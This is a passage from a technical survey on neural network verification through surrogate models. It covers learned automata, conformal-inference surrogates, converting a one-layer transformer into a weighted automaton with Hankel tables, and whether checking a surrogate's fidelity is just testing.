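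Some of the 142 confirmed label changes may be correct. Dynamic time warping, one of the distance measures, ignores repeated values, so the distance between 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3 is zero. The second sequence is not strictly increasing, so a correct classifier should give it a different label. RAExc found a label change in all 38 runs that used this measure. In 36 of them, the change altered the sequence's length, so a verifier limited to fixed-length inputs could not have considered it.

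An accepted automaton does not prove that the network is robust. Hong and colleagues point out that the network's answer may still change somewhere in the neighbourhood where the automaton's answer stays the same.

Learning took 92% of the running time, and it takes much longer with more registers. In one test, the time rose from 6 seconds with two registers to 1,029 seconds with six. Learning can also fail on simple tasks. On a language that requires even counts of two symbols, both networks scored 100%, but the learned automaton scored only 79%.

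A related method uses automata whose transitions carry ranges of numbers instead of single symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports a fidelity score of 100 on all 14 of its test languages, which were the seven Tomita languages and seven numerical versions of them.

### Statistical surrogates

A surrogate can also predict a number, such as how far a system is from violating its property. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds. A δ-surrogate's prediction is within δ of the true value on every input. A (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate's prediction is within δ of the true value with probability at least 1 − ε when the input is drawn from a chosen distribution.

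The networks f and g from the section on differential testing differ by at most 1 on the square, and g never exceeds 2, so f ≤ 3 everywhere on the square. On 95% of the square they differ by at most 0.69, so f ≤ 2.69 on at least 95% of it. This probabilistic limit is tighter, but f may exceed it on up to 5% of the square.

Fan and colleagues find the error limit by conformal inference, which measures a surrogate's errors on simulations not used to train it. They then classify a region of inputs as follows:

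- If the predicted safety margin stays above zero after allowing for the error, the region is "safe".
- If it stays below zero, the region is "unsafe".
- Otherwise the region is "unknown", and they split it and fit new surrogates to the parts.

A poor surrogate widens the error range and produces more "unknown" regions, but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. "Safe" still means safe with the chosen probability, for inputs drawn from the chosen distribution. If real inputs follow a different distribution, the guarantee no longer applies.

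*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network's behaviour on a dataset with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probability tables. The method uses standard statistical techniques to reduce each layer's neurons to a few features, divides each feature's range into intervals, and counts how often the intervals occur together. In one illustration, six yes-or-no variables represent a digit classifier with 5,460 neurons.

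The tables describe what usually happened on the dataset, so they cannot prove what happens on every input. Berthier and colleagues use them to detect unusual inputs while the network is running and to choose new tests. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) extracts a state machine from a recurrent network and uses it to define coverage criteria and predict which inputs the network will get wrong. Engineers can judge these uses by their results, such as how many errors the predictions catch, without showing that the surrogate matches the network on every input.

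### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

Language models produce probabilities, so a surrogate for one needs to output numbers. A weighted automaton attaches a number to each transition, multiplies the numbers along each path, and adds the products for all paths that read the same string. In October 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published a method that converts a transformer with a single attention layer into a recurrent network and then approximates that network with a weighted automaton.

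In an attention layer, every token has a key k and a value v, and the last token also has a query q. The output after n tokens is a weighted average of the values:

h = (sum over i of v_i · exp(q·k_i)) / (sum over i of exp(q·k_i))

A recurrent network can compute this one token at a time by keeping running totals. Suppose the last token's query gives two tokens, with values 4 and 1, weights of 3 and 1. The totals are 3·4 + 1·1 = 13 and 3 + 1 = 4, so the output is 13/4 = 3.25. (The published formulas keep a running average instead and then divide by the total weight again, which would give 0.81. Leaving out the last division corrects this.)

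Every weight depends on the last token's query. When a third token arrives, its query may change the weights of the first two tokens to 1 and 5, which makes the old totals useless. The construction therefore works for one fixed final query, which the recurrent network must know before it reads the first token. An ordinary recurrent network reads from left to right, so it does not know the final query in advance.

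In this one-layer model, the query depends only on the last token, so the recurrent network could keep separate totals for every token in the vocabulary. In a model with more layers, the queries in later layers depend on the whole text so far, so this solution no longer works.

The second step uses a Hankel table. Each row represents the beginning of a string, each column represents an ending, and each entry is the model's output for the two joined. For the language of strings with an even number of a's, every row matches either the row for the empty string or the row for "a". The table therefore has rank 2, which matches the automaton's two states. If the table for a transformer also has low rank, a small weighted automaton can reproduce its outputs. Otherwise, a small automaton can only approximate them, and its error depends on what the low-rank version of the table leaves out.

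The table has a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. Two symbols and a maximum length of three give 15 strings and 225 entries, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two give about 10^10 strings and 10^20 entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and have not tried the method on real transformers.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a language model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a given weighted automaton's. It doesn't require access to the weights, but the number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with string length. The underlying test separates distances below ε/3 from distances above ε, so a model whose distance falls between the two may get either answer.

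The result therefore proves nothing yet about real language models, which have many layers, feedforward networks between the attention layers, and prompts of thousands of tokens. It is also unknown whether their Hankel tables are close to low rank. If they are not, no small weighted automaton will approximate these models accurately.

Surrogates for small, specialised transformers are more practical. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) studies a transformer that turns a part's description into a sequence of operations and scored 100% on its test set. That score doesn't show how the transformer behaves when it samples its next step instead of always taking the most likely one. The paper approximates the transformer with a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. A model checker then finds the most probable sequence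 that violates a property, and engineers can inspect that sequence.

Running the network can be a bottleneck even on small problems. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), the experiment on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets used only 200 samples because each run took so much computation.

### The objection that fidelity checks are just tests

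A surrogate's fidelity is usually checked by testing, even though surrogates are supposed to provide something that testing cannot. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove for their method that, with high confidence, the network violates the property on less than a share ε of random strings. Random testing without an automaton gives the same kind of guarantee, and for a single check with ε = 1% and 95% confidence, about 300 strings tested directly against the property are enough. The proof about the automaton covers strings of every length, but that part of the guarantee doesn't carry over to the network.

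One argument for surrogates is that a single fidelity check can serve many properties. If a surrogate and a network disagree on less than 1% of inputs, any property proved for the surrogate holds for the network on at least 99% of them, including properties that engineers think of later. However, the saving in tests is modest when the properties are known in advance, because 1,000 properties can be tested directly on one shared set of about 1,000 strings, with 95% confidence in all the results together.

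A stronger reply is that surrogates help engineers find and understand failures. The search that found "25.net" took only seconds, while random sampling found nothing in 400 seconds. Loops in the learned automata also made it possible to extend a single mistake to a whole family of similar ones. These results don't depend on how closely the surrogate matches the network, because every failure is confirmed by running the network itself.

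An engineer could also try to prove that the surrogate agrees with the network on every input in a region, instead of estimating fidelity from samples. But this agreement is itself a property of the network, so a verifier that could prove it might well be able to prove the original property directly. Merging neurons avoids this problem by building the agreement into the smaller network, but it reduces the size much less.
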